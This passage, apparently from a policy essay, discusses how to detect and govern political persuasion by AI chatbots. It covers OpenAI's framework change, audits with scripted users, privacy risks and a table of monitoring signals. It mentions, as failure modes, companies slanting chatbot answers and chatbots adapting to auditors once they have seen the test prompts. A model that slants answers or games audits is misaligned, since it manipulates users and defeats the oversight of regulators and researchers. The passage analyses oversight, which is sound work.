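In April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But OpenAI also signed the European code, which commits it to assessing this risk.

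OpenAI's decision is easier to defend than it may appear, because a test of how persuasive a model can be doesn't reveal whether anyone is using it to persuade. The investigations that exposed Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines did reveal such use. However, those investigations look for customers who misuse the product, and neither they nor capability tests would reveal that the company itself was slanting the answers. A company's framework is also a promise that the company can rewrite.

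### Monitoring lawful speech

Governments could require regular audits of chatbots' political answers, but someone would have to define a balanced answer. Newspapers may lawfully favour a candidate, and a company might claim the same freedom for its chatbot. A regulator with the power to punish imbalance could also use that power against chatbots that criticise the government.

A narrower rule would let companies favour a side but require them to disclose any instruction to do so and to announce changes in how a chatbot handles political questions. Independent researchers could run the audits and publish their prompts afterwards, so that readers could judge the results. Such a rule would miss a slant that came from training. Companies could also change their chatbots' answers once they had seen the prompts, so the researchers would need new prompts for each audit.

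A more serious problem is that searching users' conversations for signs of influence also reveals what those users think about politics. Grouped summaries reduce the risk, but a government that could demand the underlying records would learn far more about its citizens than about the chatbot. Audits with scripted users avoid this problem because they don't use real people's conversations.

| Signal | What it reveals | Who receives it | Who could act | How it fails |
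|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether people liked the answer | Company | Company | People may like being influenced |
| Complaints | Influence that users notice | Company, sometimes a regulator or newspaper | Any of them | People also complain about honest chatbots |
| Output audit | Slanted or changed answers | Auditor, then the public | Regulators, journalists, customers | Chatbots adapt to auditors; intent stays unclear |
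| Opinion survey | Actual shifts in opinion | Researchers | Regulators, courts | Needs thousands of people and an unaffected group |
| Warning during the conversation | Suspected tactics | User | User | Poor detection from text alone; many false flags |
| Predicted belief change | Conversations likely to change minds | Company or auditor | Company, regulators | Large errors; also counts good advice |
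| Company logs | Rare patterns across many users | Company | Company | The suspect holds the evidence; privacy |
| Outside assessor | Instructions and training records | Assessor, perhaps the public | Company, regulators | The company may limit access and publication |
| Notice afterwards | Past influence on particular users | Affected users | Users, courts, regulators | Comes late; can lower trust in honest systems |
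| AI label | That AI made the content | Users, platforms | Users, platforms | Reveals neither slant nor sponsor; easy to omit |
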